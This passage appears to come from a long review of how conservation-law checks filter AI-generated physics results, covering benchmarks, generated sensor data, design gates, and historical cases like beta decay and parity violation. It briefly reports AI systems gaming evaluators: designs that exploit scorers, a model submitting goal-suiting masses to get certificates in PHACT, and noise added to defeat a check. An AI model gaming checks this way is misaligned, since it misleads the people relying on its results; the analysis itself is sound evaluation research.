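Suppose a search for the law of gravity returns a force that weakens with distance as 1/*r*^2.1 instead of 1/*r*². More generally, let the Sun pull a planet towards it with an acceleration of *k*/*r*ⁿ. The pull acts along the line between them, so it exerts no twist on the planet, and angular momentum stays constant for any *n*. For the energy, take ½*v*² plus a potential energy *U*(*r*) whose slope is *k*/*r*ⁿ:

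*U* = −*k* / ((*n* − 1)*r*^(*n*−1)).

As the planet moves, its kinetic energy changes at the rate −(*k*/*r*ⁿ)(d*r*/d*t*) and its potential energy at the rate +(*k*/*r*ⁿ)(d*r*/d*t*). These rates sum to zero for every *n*, so a symbolic check passes both *n* = 2 and *n* = 2.1.

A stricter program could fix the potential energy at −*k*/*r* in advance. The wrong law would then leave a residual of *k*(1/*r*² − 1/*r*^2.1)(d*r*/d*t*) and fail the check. But to write that check, a programmer would already have to know the law that the search is meant to find.

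Orbits do distinguish the two laws. If ℓ is the angular momentum per unit of mass, the planet's distance from the Sun obeys

d²*r*/d*t*² = ℓ²/*r*³ − *k*/*r*ⁿ.

On a circular orbit the two terms on the right cancel. For a small displacement *x* from that circle, expanding both terms gives

d²*x*/d*t*² = −(3 − *n*)ω²*x*,

where ω is the planet's angular speed. The distance therefore oscillates like a mass on a spring, √(3 − *n*) times for each trip round the Sun, and the angle between successive closest approaches is 2π/√(3 − *n*). For *n* = 2 this is exactly 360°, and the closest approach always happens in the same place. For *n* = 2.1 it is 360°/√0.9 ≈ 379.5°, so the closest approach moves forward by about 19.5° per orbit. Nobody who had tracked a planet for a few orbits could miss that.

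The data have to contain enough information to determine *n*, though. A single, perfectly circular orbit fits any *n*, because the search can adjust *k* to match. Several planets together are enough, even if all their orbits are circular, because their periods grow as *r*^((*n*+1)/2). Neptune's orbit is about 78 times as large as Mercury's, so the ratio of their periods differs by 24% between the two exponents.

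Astronomers once took a law of this kind seriously. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power of about 2.00000016, rather than 2, to explain why Mercury's closest approach to the Sun advances by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. His law fitted Mercury's orbit and conserved energy and angular momentum exactly. Calculations of the Moon's orbit later ruled it out, and general relativity explained Mercury's extra advance in 1915.

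### Networks with conservation built in

Researchers built exact conservation into neural networks before language-model search, and the results suggest how much it improves accuracy. In 2019 Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski introduced Hamiltonian neural networks, which learn an energy function from data and use Hamilton's equations to compute motion from it. That motion conserves the learned energy, apart from small errors in the time steps, even if the function is wrong. On a mass on a spring and a pendulum, the network predicted the immediate motion about as accurately as an ordinary network, but over long runs the energy of its predicted motion stayed much closer to the true value.

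Hamiltonian networks generalised better on some systems, and in 2022 Gruver and colleagues traced the improvement to modelling acceleration directly and avoiding needlessly complicated coordinates. Researchers had previously credited energy conservation. But when Gruver and colleagues relaxed the built-in assumptions, networks without the conservation constraint did as well or better on systems that conserve energy, and much better on systems that don't.

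In climate modelling, Beucler and colleagues (2021) had a network predict most of its outputs and used a fixed final layer to calculate the rest from conservation equations. The totals then balanced to within rounding error. Overall accuracy was no worse, and errors fell in the outputs that the constraints affected most.

This kind of layer can also spread an error. Suppose two energy flows must add up to 100 watts and their true values are 60 and 40. If the network predicts 70 for the first, the layer calculates 30 for the second. The total is exact, but both flows are off by 10 watts.

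### Data calculated from the law

Made-up measurements can obey a physical law perfectly. In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write programs that generate readings for a short circuit. One prompt gave the nominal voltages and currents and named the instruments, including a current sensor rated for 20 amperes. Another gave the full procedure of a real experiment, in which diodes limit the voltage. Each program had to output voltage, current, resistance and power over ten minutes. Kimuya and colleagues compared the output with measurements they had taken earlier from the real circuit.

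Their most prominent test was Ohm's law, which says that voltage equals current times resistance. For every row, they divided the voltage by the current and subtracted the result from the resistance in the table. At the 2.5-volt setting the three data sets looked like this:

| | Program, short prompt | Program, full procedure | Real circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average voltage | 2.50 V | 0.05 V | 0.91 V |
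| Average current | 50.0 A | 4.9 A | 8.5 A |
| Typical Ohm's-law residual | about 10⁻¹⁷ Ω | about 10⁻¹⁷ Ω | 0.006 Ω |

The generated data obey the law about a hundred trillion times more closely than the real data. An ordinary check sets only an upper limit on the residual, so it would pass the generated data and might reject the real data.

The tiny residual that Kimuya and colleagues call physically impossible comes from the way the data were generated. The prompts called for a computed resistance, and according to the paper's appendix, the typical program for the short prompt adds independent noise to the voltage and the current, then divides the voltage by the current. The residual is that ratio minus itself, which is zero apart from rounding. Genuine readings would give the same zero if the resistance were calculated this way. Kimuya and colleagues argue that independent noise in the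 voltage and current readings should keep their ratio from matching the resistance exactly, which would be true if a third instrument had measured the resistance.

In the real data, for example, the power column equals voltage times current to within about 10⁻¹⁵ watts, presumably because somebody calculated it that way. If the resistance column was also calculated from the recorded voltages and currents, noise in those readings can't explain its residual of 0.006 ohms. Averaging or rounding could explain it, since truncating every resistance to two decimal places, for instance, would produce an error of similar size.

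Other tests do separate the generated data from the real data. The program written from the short prompt produced readings averaging 50 amperes for a sensor rated for 20, so a check on the sensor's range would have rejected its output. Because electronic noise drifts slowly, successive voltage readings in the real circuit had a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.05 in that program's output. The current generated with the full procedure had far too many extreme values.

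A lower limit on the residual would flag data that agree too well with a law, but one more line of code could defeat it by adding noise to the resistance column.

The study's general conclusion goes well beyond this evidence. Kimuya and colleagues argue that language models of this type can't produce valid data beyond a "novelty horizon" set by their training data, and that neither larger models nor better prompts will change this. They tested one model on one circuit, with two levels of guidance. They also had the model write the numbers directly instead of through a program. They count the near-zero residuals from that test as confirmation, though the prompts again asked for resistance alongside voltage and current. They argue that the circuit lies outside the training data, but they didn't measure whether it does.

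The physical model that the paper uses as its standard, a modified Ohm's law with an extra term for the diodes, also fits the real circuit poorly. Fitted to the real measurements, it predicts the voltage slightly worse than a constant would (*R*² of −0.063 and −0.027). The fitted resistance is 0.001 ohms, the lowest value the procedure allowed, and the paper treats hitting that limit as a sign of failure in the generated data. The study still shows that GPT-5.2, given these prompts, wrote unrealistic simulators of this experiment.

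### Valid devices that miss their targets

An engineering design can pass many physical checks and still not do its job. *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 tasks in which AI agents design optical components and circuits, mostly on silicon chips. In 16 of these, called Design tasks, the agent chooses its own way to meet a specification, and in the other 10 it must rebuild a device from a published paper. The agent can test its work in a simulator a limited number of times, and a separate program then rebuilds and grades the final design.

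Before grading performance, the program applies a series of pass-or-fail checks, about 50 in the circuit tasks. A design that fails any of them scores zero.

| Gate | Typical requirement |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing rules | Shapes and gaps are large enough for a chip factory to make |
| Connections | The drawn layout connects its parts as the circuit diagram does |
| Operating limits | No heater uses more than 50 milliwatts; no part gets hotter than 340 K |
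| Energy | No more light comes out than went in |
| Numerical validity | The simulation converged and returned finite numbers |

The energy gate is simplest in a task about a bend that guides light round a corner, where the transmission *T*, the fraction of light that gets through, must satisfy 0 < *T* ≤ 1. For circuits with several inputs and outputs, a matrix *S* turns the amplitudes of the incoming light into those of the outgoing light. The square of its largest singular value is the highest possible ratio of output power to input power for any combination of inputs. In one filter task, the largest singular value may not exceed 1.0001, which allows 0.02% excess power for numerical error.

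These limits can rule out a design but can't show that it performs well. A bend that loses 99% of its light as heat or stray radiation still conserves energy, and its transmission of 0.01 is valid, but the performance target for that task is 0.96.

GPT-6 Astra produced valid designs for all 16 Design tasks, but only two met their performance targets. Claude Opus 5.5 produced 15 valid designs and GPT-6.1 Sol 14, and each also met the targets on two tasks. Adding up the published results for all 11 combinations of model and agent software gives 106 valid designs out of 176, and 17 of those 106 (16%) met their targets. In the rebuilding tasks, all 110 submissions were valid and 25 met the targets.

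A device that misses a target can still be useful. To pass, a design must come within 5% of every target, and some tasks have many. The eight-channel wavelength splitter, for instance, has separate limits on position, width, ripple and stray peaks for each channel. Astra's designs matched or beat the reference on a combined measure of performance in nine of the 16 tasks. Some sets of targets may also be unattainable. Momeni and colleagues required experts to produce a valid reference design for each Design task, but a valid design need not meet the targets. Most agents had only one attempt per task.

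Astra's record suggests that gates are good at getting agents to satisfy them. While Astra worked on the Design tasks, the program reported problems with 148 of its trial designs and none of its final designs, but performance was harder to fix.

This kind of false accept does little damage in a search, because the evaluator measures performance and gives poor designs low scores. Designs that exploit the evaluator, such as the leaking neutron beam and the floating solar panels, are more dangerous because they score well.

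### Formulas that fail scientific review

A formula can predict measurements well and still behave in a way that scientists in the field would reject. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark that scores a formula's predictions and its behavior separately. Its 118 problems come from current research in six disciplines, and each includes data and published formulas.

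The score for fit compares a formula's error on held-out data with that of the best published formula:

fit = 1 − ½ × (error of the new formula / error of the best published formula),

with negative values set to zero. A formula that ties with the published one scores 0.5, and one with twice the error scores 0. (Some tasks use an equivalent formula based on *R*².) The score for validity is the share of requirements from the scientific literature that the formula meets. Typical requirements are that a quantity never becomes negative, rises steadily with another quantity or approaches a known limit. GPT-5.4-mini judges each requirement, running the formula where that helps, and it agreed with a panel of five experts on 92% of a sample. A formula that hides a table of data or too many fitted constants gets zero for validity.

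| Model | Fit | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 43.8% | 72.7% |

GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 Sol are eleven points apart in fit and two points apart in validity. Huang and colleagues also compared formulas from different models on the same task. The formula with the better fit also had the higher validity in 53.6% of 9,279 pairs. Ties in validity count as half, so 50% would mean no relation. Ties pull the figure towards 50%. If half of the pairs were ties, for example, the better-fitting formula would be more valid in 57% of the rest. Agreement rose to 66.4% when the fit scores differed by at least 0.4.

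One task concerns how readily gold nuclei capture neutrons of different energies. The capture rate has a sharp peak, called a resonance, at a particular energy. Qwen3.7-Max submitted the formula with the best fit (0.73), but the formula includes a second resonance, near 47 electronvolts, that is absent from the data. The formula met two of the five requirements and broke the rule against hidden constants, so its validity score was zero. The extra resonance violates no conservation law, because energy and charge are conserved when a nucleus captures a neutron at 47 electronvolts, just as they are at any other energy.

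The opposite combination, a formula that meets every scientific requirement but fits the data poorly, may matter more for anyone relying on checks. In another task, models had to find a formula for how a measure of the proton's electric charge distribution changes with *Q*², the square of the momentum that an electron transfers when it scatters off the proton. The training data end at *Q*² = 1.83 and the test data go up to 5.85. Seven of the 14 models submitted formulas that met every scientific requirement but scored zero for fit.

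In its recorded attempt, GPT-5.4-mini tried several families of formula. The best-fitting ones had nearly the same training error, about 0.012, but their predictions at *Q*² = 5.85 ranged from 0.09 to 1.02. At *Q*² = 0, the measure depends only on the proton's total charge and must equal 1. All of the families met this physical constraint, but it does not constrain the curve at high *Q*². The formula that GPT-5.4-mini chose had a perfect validity score, but its fit of 0.44 was below the published formula's.

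### Simulations of the wrong event

When a language model writes a simulation, physical checks can confirm that the objects obey the laws of motion without confirming that they do what the user asked for. *PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,200 descriptions of physical scenes, such as a cloth falling over a sphere, each with a program that simulates it correctly. Models must write such a program from the description alone.

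Experts wrote 436 assertions, or short tests on the simulated positions and speeds, for the 200 test scenes. One requires a ball's first rebound to reach between 60% and 95% of the height from which it fell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model tested, passed 23.8% of the assertions, and a team of agents that Xie and colleagues had trained for the task passed 70.6%. The general-purpose models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. Some of the failures come from programs that crashed, because every assertion about a crashed program counts as failed.

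If a program runs but fails an assertion, there is an error somewhere. But each scene has only about two assertions, so a program can pass them while most of the scene goes unchecked. For example, if the description asks for a ball on a trampoline and the program drops it on a hard floor, a rebound to 80% still passes the rebound test.

The benchmark also measures conservation directly. In collisions, for instance, momentum may drift by no more than 5%, with a similar test on kinetic energy when the objects bounce without loss. Simple arithmetic shows what such tests can miss. Let a 2 kg ball moving at 3 m/s hit a 1 kg ball at rest, so that the total momentum is 6 kg·m/s and the kinetic energy 9 joules. After a head-on, lossless collision:

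| Outcome | Speed of the 2 kg ball | Speed of the 1 kg ball | Momentum | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The balls bounce | 1 m/s | 4 m/s | 2 + 4 = 6 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| One passes through the other | 3 m/s | 0 m/s | 6 + 0 = 6 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

The two conservation equations have exactly these two solutions, and in one of them the balls never collide, so a simulator that failed to detect the contact would still conserve both momentum and energy. The checks are weaker in three dimensions. The two velocities after the collision have six components, but there are only four equations, three for momentum and one for energy. The equations don't determine the direction in which the balls separate, so a simulation could pass with the balls moving apart at the wrong angle.

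A test that the balls never overlap would catch the first error. The benchmark runs an overlap test on soft bodies and fluids, where it can't rely on energy conservation. Catching the wrong angle requires a calculation based on the balls' shapes and the point where they touched.

### Claims about causes

Some claims have no residual to check. Suppose a search finds that a friction term of −*cv* describes how a pendulum slows down, and the model adds that air resistance is the cause. Friction at the pivot could produce the same term. Both explanations predict the same motion and the same heat loss of *cv*² joules per second, so every energy check gives the same result for both.

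A false causal claim can pass every conservation check, because a balance equation uses only the values that occurred, while a causal claim is about what would happen if somebody changed one thing and left the rest alone. Ohm's law, for example, holds whether the power supply fixes the voltage and the current follows, or the reverse. To test whether air causes a pendulum's damping, someone could pump out the air and measure again. A search program can help by requiring the model to turn each causal explanation into a prediction of this kind, which an experiment or simulator can then test.

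In the second part of SciLaws-Bench, a model can predict well without finding the underlying structure. Huang and colleagues altered a published formula for each problem, hid the result in a simulator and let the models choose which experiments to run. GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden formula in 42% of the tasks, more often than any other model. Its score on a task had almost no correlation (0.06) with how well its formula for the same problem had fitted the real data. The two scores needn't agree closely, since the hidden formulas differ from the published ones. But on one problem, the absorption of light in a solution, all 14 models found the familiar published part of the formula and none found the whole.

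Balance equations are even less able to test claims about what a result means, such as the novelty horizon. If every voltage and current in that study were accurate, the claim about all models of this type would still depend on how other models perform on other circuits.

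## When does a hard check reject something true?

A hard check can reject a true claim because of counting noise, as when 250 detected neutrons put a legitimate design over its limit. Measuring for longer fixes this, but it doesn't help if the programmer drew the system's boundary in the wrong place, applied a law to the wrong quantity, or relied on a law that doesn't hold in that case.

### A boundary that leaves out the outside air

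A heat pump warms a house by moving heat into it from the colder air outside, much as a refrigerator moves heat from its interior into the kitchen. Suppose a candidate design uses 1 kilowatt of electricity and delivers 3.5 kilowatts of heat. A check that counts only the electricity as input finds an efficiency of 350% and rejects the design for creating 2.5 kilowatts from nothing. But heat pumps with figures like these are on sale. The missing heat comes from the outside air, which leaves the machine colder than it entered:

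3.5 kW into the house = 1 kW of electricity + 2.5 kW from the air.

Raising the limit from 100% to some generous round number would be a poor repair. The second law of thermodynamics supplies the right one. With the house at *T*h = 293 K and the air at *T*c = 273 K,

heat delivered / electricity used ≤ *T*h/(*T*h − *T*c) = 293/20 ≈ 14.7.

The design easily passes the corrected check. A heat pump claimed to deliver 20 kilowatts of heat from 1 kilowatt of electricity would also conserve energy, with 19 kilowatts coming from the air. But the air would lose 19,000/273 ≈ 69.6 watts per kelvin of entropy, and the house would gain only 20,000/293 ≈ 68.3. Total entropy would fall, so the check rejects the claim.

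A boundary in time can cause the same error. A storage heater charges at night and releases its heat during the day, so a check that covers only one afternoon would reject it for giving out heat while using no electricity. The ceiling of 2.59 calculated earlier for the solar panels also depends on a boundary, because it counts only sunlight that enters the box directly. If a white wall next door reflected more light into the box, a real design could exceed the ceiling.

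### A supernova method accused of breaking momentum conservation

In November 2026 Casey Handmer reported on X that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in an audit of 50,000 published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026) replied in *In defense of astrophysics* that nearly all of these papers received only a shallow screening for things like plagiarism and retractions, which found very little. The 872 charges came from a closer reading of 659 papers.

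Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, published an assessment by Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, of a few of the audit's charges. One charge was that simulated galaxies matched observations of their heavy elements only because the paper mixed calibrations. Torrey answered that "match" was perhaps generous but that evidence supported it, so it wasn't an error. He added that the audit's correction relied on a single calibration, which researchers in the field generally avoid. Torrey co-wrote a paper criticising the one he defends here, which makes his defence more credible. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors the AI reported are its own mistakes and that experts spotted them quickly, although a few charges can't establish a rate for the whole list.

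Another charge that Durrett discusses concerns a conservation law. It accuses Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues (2017), in *How To Model Supernovae in Simulations of Star and Galaxy Formation*, of breaking the exact momentum conservation that they claim. In their simulation of a galaxy like the Milky Way, each element of gas has a mass of 7,000 Suns, far too coarse to show how a single explosion develops. The program therefore calculates what the explosion would do and divides the result among neighbouring elements:

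1. Each neighbour receives a share of the ejected mass and an outward push. The program adjusts the pushes so that, added as vectors, they come to exactly zero in the star's frame.
2. The program multiplies each push by a boost, because hot gas keeps expanding and pushing outward until it cools. The boost is the smaller of √(1 + *m*/Δ*m*) and *p*t/*p*ej, where *m* is the neighbour's mass, Δ*m* the mass it receives, *p*ej the momentum of the ejected material and *p*t the outward momentum once the gas has cooled.

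A check could misapply conservation of momentum here in two ways. The first is to add up the sizes of the pushes and ignore their directions. For 10 solar masses of ejecta with the standard explosion energy, in gas with one atom per cubic centimetre, that sum grows by a factor of about 15, but the total momentum stays the same because equal pushes in opposite directions cancel. The second is to count only the gas. If the star moves at 200 km/s, its ejecta carry that motion into the gas, and the gas gains exactly the momentum that the star loses.

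The audit's objection is subtler because it concerns the "per-neighbour" boost. Take two neighbours on opposite sides of the star, each receiving half the ejecta. With a boost of 15 for both, the pushes are +7.5 and −7.5 times *p*ej and cancel. If the gas on one side is ten times as dense and the program calculates *p*t from each neighbour's density, the boosts are about 15 and 11. The pushes then leave a net momentum of 2*p*ej, about 15% of the total outward momentum.

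Whether that happens depends on the implementation. Hopkins and colleagues define the density in the formula for *p*t as that of the gas surrounding the explosion, which suggests one value for all neighbours. The boost *p*t/*p*ej would then be the same everywhere, and the sum would stay at zero. The square root does vary between neighbours, but with 7,000-Sun elements it is always above 26, so the program never uses it in this example. In their dwarf galaxy, with 250-Sun elements, it can apply to a neighbour that receives more than about a ninth of the ejecta, and the sum can then differ from zero. The published equations therefore give some support to the charge as an objection to the word "exact". A program could settle the matter by adding up the momentum vectors after each explosion.

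Even a confirmed momentum residual wouldn't show that the method is bad. Hopkins and colleagues found that it reproduced the energy and momentum of detailed explosion simulations at every resolution they tried. A common alternative, which injects only heat, was wrong by orders of magnitude once resolution elements exceeded about 100 solar masses. But injecting heat adds no net momentum, so the alternative passes a momentum check perfectly. A search for better methods that required exact momentum conservation could therefore discard the more accurate method and keep the worse one.

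Sometimes a coarse simulation can't satisfy every law at once. If a 1 kg lump of gas at rest receives a push of 2 kg·m/s, it gains 2 joules. If it was already moving at 10 m/s in the same direction, it gains 22 joules, and if two opposite pushes arrive in one time step, it gains none. The energy added therefore differs from the energy the supernova supplied. *Modeling supernova feedback in galaxy formation simulations with energy-conserving momentum injection* (2026) presents a correction for both effects that violates momentum conservation. Without the correction, low-resolution runs formed as little as 59% of the stars, by mass, that high-resolution runs formed, and with it the two agreed well. However, the violation hinders the formation of discs when the program spreads the pushes over galactic distances. For such approximations, a tolerance based on the size and effect of the violation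 would work better than requiring exact conservation.

### Energy missing from beta decay

In the 1920s, a correct description of beta decay would have failed an energy check. In this kind of radioactivity, a nucleus turns into a slightly lighter one and emits an electron. If nothing else comes out, conservation of energy and momentum give two equations for two unknowns, the speeds of the nucleus and the electron, so every electron from the same kind of decay must have the same energy. But physicists measured a continuous range of energies up to a maximum.

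The electrons might have started out with equal energy and lost some on the way to the detector. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this by trapping the electrons from a radioactive form of bismuth in a calorimeter, which measures heat. Any energy the electrons lost on the way would have stayed inside. The maximum was about 1.05 million electronvolts per decay, but they found an average of only about 0.35 million, so two thirds of the energy was missing.

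Niels Bohr was prepared to accept that energy stays constant only on average over many decays, and said in 1930 that physicists had no argument for upholding the energy principle in beta decay. That December, Wolfgang Pauli proposed that a light, uncharged particle leaves with the electron and escapes undetected. The two particles share a fixed amount of energy in varying proportions.

The particle's properties followed from the residuals. Charge already balanced, so the particle had to be neutral. Spin, the built-in angular momentum of particles, was off by half a unit, so the particle needed a spin of one half. The energy missing from an individual electron ranged from zero to the maximum, so the particle had to be very light, because a heavier one would always have taken some energy for its mass. A rejection message listing these residuals would have nearly specified the neutrino.

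Physicists later inferred another particle from electric charges that didn't cancel. *A Window on Absolutely Everything*, a physics blog post by 4gravitons, explains that the charges of the known quarks, electrons and neutrinos had to add up to zero, but didn't. In the heaviest family, the bottom quark has a charge of −1/3 and comes in three varieties, which gives −1. The tau, a heavy relative of the electron, adds another −1, and its neutrino adds nothing. A missing quark with a charge of +2/3, also in three varieties, would add +2 and bring the total to zero. Experimenters found this particle, the top quark, in 1995.

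Inferring an unseen object from a failed check is risky, because such an object can be proposed to explain almost any failure. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier explained the drift in Mercury's orbit by an undiscovered planet, later called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Pauli's particle, the neutrino, was supported by tests of further predictions. If the electron and neutrino shared a fixed total energy in each beta decay, no electron could exceed a certain maximum energy, whereas if energy were conserved only on average, some could. Measurements in the 1930s supported a sharp limit, and in 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos from a nuclear reactor.

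### The mirror rule that failed

Physicists also assumed that the mirror image of any possible process is possible too. By the mid-1950s, they had observed what seemed to be two particles, called theta and tau (unrelated to the modern tau), with the same mass and lifetime. Theta decayed into two pions and tau into three. These outcomes behave differently under reflection, so the rule implied that theta and tau were different particles, which made their matching mass and lifetime an awkward coincidence.

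In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang reviewed the evidence for the rule. Experiments supported it well for electromagnetism and the strong nuclear force, but nobody had tested it for the weak force, which causes beta decay. Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues then cooled cobalt-60 to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei. Let θ be the angle between a nucleus's spin and the direction of the emitted electron. The emission rate has the form

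rate ∝ 1 + *a* cos θ.

Reflecting all positions through a point reverses the electron's direction but leaves the spin unchanged, so cos θ changes sign. Mirror symmetry therefore requires *a* = 0. Wu's team found that *a* was negative, meaning that more electrons left opposite to the spin than along it. If *a* = −0.4, for example, the rates in those two directions are 1.4 and 0.6. Theta and tau turned out to be the same particle, now called the kaon.

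A symbolic check for mirror symmetry would have rejected the correct formula no matter how well it fit the data. If the rule had been built into the grammar, as parity is in SymLang, the search could never have generated the cosine term.

Pauli was right to trust energy conservation, but he was also ready to bet on mirror symmetry, which failed. Confidence in a law was therefore a poor guide to whether it would hold. It was more useful to ask, as Lee and Yang did, whether anyone had tested the law in the kind of process under discussion.

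### Simulated worlds with altered laws

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models can discover laws that contradict textbooks. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026) contains 22 simulated worlds of interacting particles. An agent chooses the starting positions, speeds and charges of test particles, and the simulator returns their paths with 5% noise. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. To pass, the agent needs a prediction error below 10% of the natural variation in the paths and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 for its explanation, which Claude Opus 4.6 grades against a rubric written by experts.

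| Model | Average explanation score | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 1.8% | 9.1% |

Newer models have since replaced the leaders. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but had the lower explanation score of the top two.

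Agents in DiscoverPhysics are warned that the laws may differ from ours. Yang, Wang and colleagues gave models neither that warning nor a task in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (October 2026). In their framework, LongChang, a model can push, throw and measure balls and boxes in a simulated room, and it can build instruments. One scene follows ordinary physics, and 14 others each alter one law. The model gets up to 100 turns to explore and then writes a report. GPT-6.1-Sol grades the report and counts a discovery only if the law is stated correctly and the recorded experiments support it.

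GPT-6-Astra made discoveries in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. Astra's experiments supported its claims in 97.6% of runs, but it stated the full law in only 19.0%. In one scene, it showed that two red balls attract each other but not how the force depends on distance. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 16.7% of runs, always without adequate evidence. Raising the limit to 500 turns didn't help Astra, which stopped after about 40 either way.

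### Which altered laws a conservation check would reject

Neither benchmark filters candidates with a conservation check, but the force laws show what such a check would do. In DiscoverPhysics, each particle can have a source charge *s*, which sets how strongly it pulls on others, and a response charge *c*, which sets how strongly it feels their pull. In a simple case, the force on particle 1 from particle 2 is *c*₁*s*₂*g*(*t*)*f*(*r*), where *f* depends on distance and *g* on time. The force on particle 2 points the other way and has the strength *c*₂*s*₁*g*(*t*)*f*(*r*). Total momentum therefore changes at a rate proportional to

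*c*₁*s*₂ − *c*₂*s*₁,

which is zero for ordinary particles with *s* = *c*. With *c*₁ = *c*₂ = 1, *s*₁ = 1 and *s*₂ = −1, particle 2 chases particle 1 while particle 1 flees. If each has a mass of 1 kg and feels a force of 1 newton, both move at 10 m/s after ten seconds, and the pair has gained 100 joules from nowhere.

Energy also changes if *g* varies with time. For a potential energy *g*(*t*)*u*(*r*), the calculation used earlier for the spring gives d*E*/d*t* = (d*g*/d*t*)*u*(*r*).

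| Altered law | Result of an ordinary conservation check |
|---|---|
| Gravity that fades faster or slower with distance | Passes: energy, momentum and angular momentum stay constant |
| Force whose strength varies with time | Fails on energy, passes on momentum |
| Source charge that differs from response charge | Usually fails on momentum |
| Hidden particles | Fails if the check counts only visible particles |
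| Two balls that rise when close together (LongChang) | Fails on energy |
| Red ball that accelerates north by itself (LongChang) | Fails on energy and momentum |
| Balls that swap colours when they collide (LongChang) | Passes |

The hidden particles pose the same problem as the neutrino, since the complete totals may balance even though the visible ones don't. The rising balls would permit a perpetual motion machine. If two 1 kg balls are brought together, rise by a metre, and are then moved apart and fall, each cycle yields about 20 joules, provided that moving them sideways takes no work. A check that rejected such a law would be rejecting the correct answer for these simulated worlds.

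### Whether models fall back on textbook physics

The evidence for a fallback is mixed. GPT-5.5's pass rate in DiscoverPhysics stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, though its prediction error kept falling. Wiemann and colleagues think it settled on a law early and then adjusted the parameters. They report that most of its failures came from never considering the right kind of law. They also cite a study of eight scientific fields in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of their reasoning records.

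But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did well in a world where the force periodically reverses, which breaks energy conservation. Most other models failed there. The same two models did worse than others in the world named after Coulomb, who discovered the ordinary law of electric force. A bias toward familiar laws doesn't explain that pattern.

In LongChang, Astra's discovery rate rose from 16.7% (7 of 42 runs) to 28.6% (12 of 42) when Yang and colleagues told it that laws might differ and gave it a clue about the scene. The difference could be due to chance, and the clue may have mattered more than the warning. Inattention seems at least as important as prior belief. In one scene, a stationary red ball started moving while Astra held a different ball, and Astra dropped its plan to investigate. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement but carried on with its planned tests.

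Models also report new physics where there is none. In the ordinary scene, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports, either for claiming an altered law or for giving an unsupported explanation of ordinary physics. DeepSeek-Flash attributed a ball's longer travel across a grey floor tile to lower friction, but the ball had already been moving before each push. A search with no conservation check would have to handle many such claims.

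A search program can counter both errors by requiring the model to consider several explanations at once. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026), a small language model proposes many laws, and a larger one selects a main hypothesis and its rivals. The program then chooses the experiment on which their predictions differ most, refits every law to the result and drops those that become unstable. For example, suppose two competing laws describe forces that fall as 1/*r*² and 1/*r*^2.1 and are equal at *r* = 1. Measuring at *r* = 1 can't distinguish them, but at *r* = 10 their predictions differ by 26%.

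With GPT-4o-mini, the method recovered 67.6% of the formulas in NewtonBench, a set of deliberately altered physical laws. So even a weak model can find an altered law instead of repeating the textbook version if the program makes it compare alternatives. The task was easier than DiscoverPhysics in other ways, because the measurements had no noise and the relevant variables were known in advance. The recovery rate was 35.1% on enzyme reactions with distracting variables.

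### Conditions written into the check

Many false rejects are avoidable if the check tests a law's conditions before it applies the law.

| Law | Conditions to test first |
|---|---|
| Energy stays constant | The list of inflows, outflows and stored energy is complete, and the forces don't depend explicitly on time |
| Momentum stays constant | No outside force acts, and the list includes everything that can carry momentum |
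| Mirror symmetry | The process doesn't involve the weak force |
| Phase-space density can't rise | The optics are passive |

If the program can't determine whether a condition holds, it can return "undetermined" instead of "rejected". This prevents the heat-pump error, but a model could then pass any energy check by declaring an inflow from the surroundings. In PHACT, a model similarly got certificates by submitting masses that suited the goal. Each declared inflow therefore needs its own check. If the heat pump's fan moves half a cubic metre of air per second, or about 0.65 kg, extracting 2.5 kilowatts cools the air by about 4 degrees, which is plausible. With a hundredth of that airflow, the air would have to cool by nearly 400 degrees, which is impossible for air that starts at 273 K.

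Conditions can only cover exceptions that somebody has thought of. Before 1956, few physicists would have added one to mirror symmetry.

### A second look at rejected candidates

A search can store rejected candidates for review instead of deleting them. Review becomes more worthwhile as models improve, because when more of the proposals are correct, a larger share of the rejections are mistakes. Suppose a check rejects 2% of correct candidates and 90% of wrong ones. If 10 of 1,000 candidates are correct, it rejects 891 wrong ones and probably no correct ones. If 950 are correct, it rejects 45 wrong ones and 19 correct ones, so 30% of the rejections are mistakes. The physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited are an extreme case, because few of the rejections were the model's fault.

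Reviewers can start with candidates that fit real measurements well but fail the check by a consistent amount. A careless error can produce a residual of any size or sign, but a missing inflow or a wrong law leaves a pattern, as in beta decay, where energy was always missing. Agreement among candidates is weak evidence if they are rewrites of a common parent, since they may all have inherited the same flaw. If a gate rejects candidates before scoring, the program would also have to score at least a sample of the rejects to find the ones that fit well.

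### Evidence strong enough to overrule a law

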